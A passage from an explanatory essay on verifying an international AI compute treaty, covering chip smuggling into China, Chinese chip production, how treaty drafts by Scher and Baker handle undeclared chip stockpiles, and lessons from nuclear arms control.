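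A treaty would change the conditions under which chips were smuggled into China. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities had no obligation to look for them. Beijing could question dealers and buyers if it wanted to comply with a treaty. But if it wanted to cheat, the smuggled chips would be the obvious ones to hide, because official sales records do not show them going to China.

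For Chinese-made chips, the party that inspectors want to check controls the producer's records. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Foreign suppliers can provide some evidence. The Center for a New American Security (2025) reported that TSMC and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had both fabricated Ascend chips, and that TSMC was under investigation for doing so. TSMC's records could therefore confirm part of Huawei's supply, but the case also shows that a company under US trade restrictions can get chips from the industry's most prominent manufacturer.

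A registry would also have to record each chip's type. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. They add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the H20 does arithmetic slowly. But the H20 may be better than an H100 at running trained models, because it has so much memory bandwidth. A cap measured in H100-equivalents suits training but would understate the capacity of these chips to run models after training.

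### How two proposals treat undeclared chips

Scher and colleagues' draft would require governments to declare any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips need only be in the same place to count as a group, so three boxed servers with eight H100s each would have to be declared. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run.

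The draft gives governments 120 days to register their chips, but its authors expect the smallest groups to take longer to find.

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Expected to be registered by |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Year 2 |

For small groups of chips, they rely mainly on sales records, paying people to surrender chips, monitoring the black market, and whistleblowers. Satellites cannot tell a warehouse of stored chips from any other warehouse, so sales records and informants matter however many chips it holds.

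An owner could try to stay under the registration threshold by splitting a reserve across many small sites. At two servers per site, the 300,000 chips would need 18,750 sites. The draft bans splitting chips to avoid registration, and so many sites would be very hard to keep secret. But an owner could probably hide a few hundred chips this way.

Baker and colleagues set a much higher threshold. They aim to verify rules only for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. One of their four goals is to verify that nobody has an undeclared collection of chips on that scale, whether in a known data center, at a separate site or spread across many places. They consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary, because owners could declare whole clusters.

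They also point out that a cheater will choose the route inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 99 percent chance of detecting misuse at declared data centers but a 20 percent chance of finding an undeclared warehouse, the cheater would use the warehouse, and the system's real chance of catching them would be about 20 percent. Recording individual serial numbers therefore seems worth the trouble for a cap on all chips. If a declaration lists only clusters, inspectors have nothing to match against invoices, and a cheater can more easily move the same servers from one inspected site to the next.

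Mauricio Baker, that study's lead author, drew encouragement from the nuclear record in an earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control had managed successfully. To prepare, researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up an initial system, even an incomplete one, whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

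One objection is that nuclear treaties kept verification manageable partly by leaving out stored warheads, which were the hardest to count. The treaties' success is good evidence that inspections of declared data centers can work, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could find a hidden warehouse of chips.

The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also falls quickly, whereas a warhead needs about as much plutonium today as it did in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year. At that rate, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years (10,000 / 3³). A counting system that misses a few thousand chips might therefore be acceptable at first but inadequate soon afterwards. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research on more efficient algorithms.

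Baker's case is stronger for the chips themselves, which inspectors can examine directly. Companies usually replace AI chips within a few years, while plutonium hidden in 1990 is still usable. His advice to start early also fits the evidence on existing stock, because every year without a registry adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to trace through invoices.
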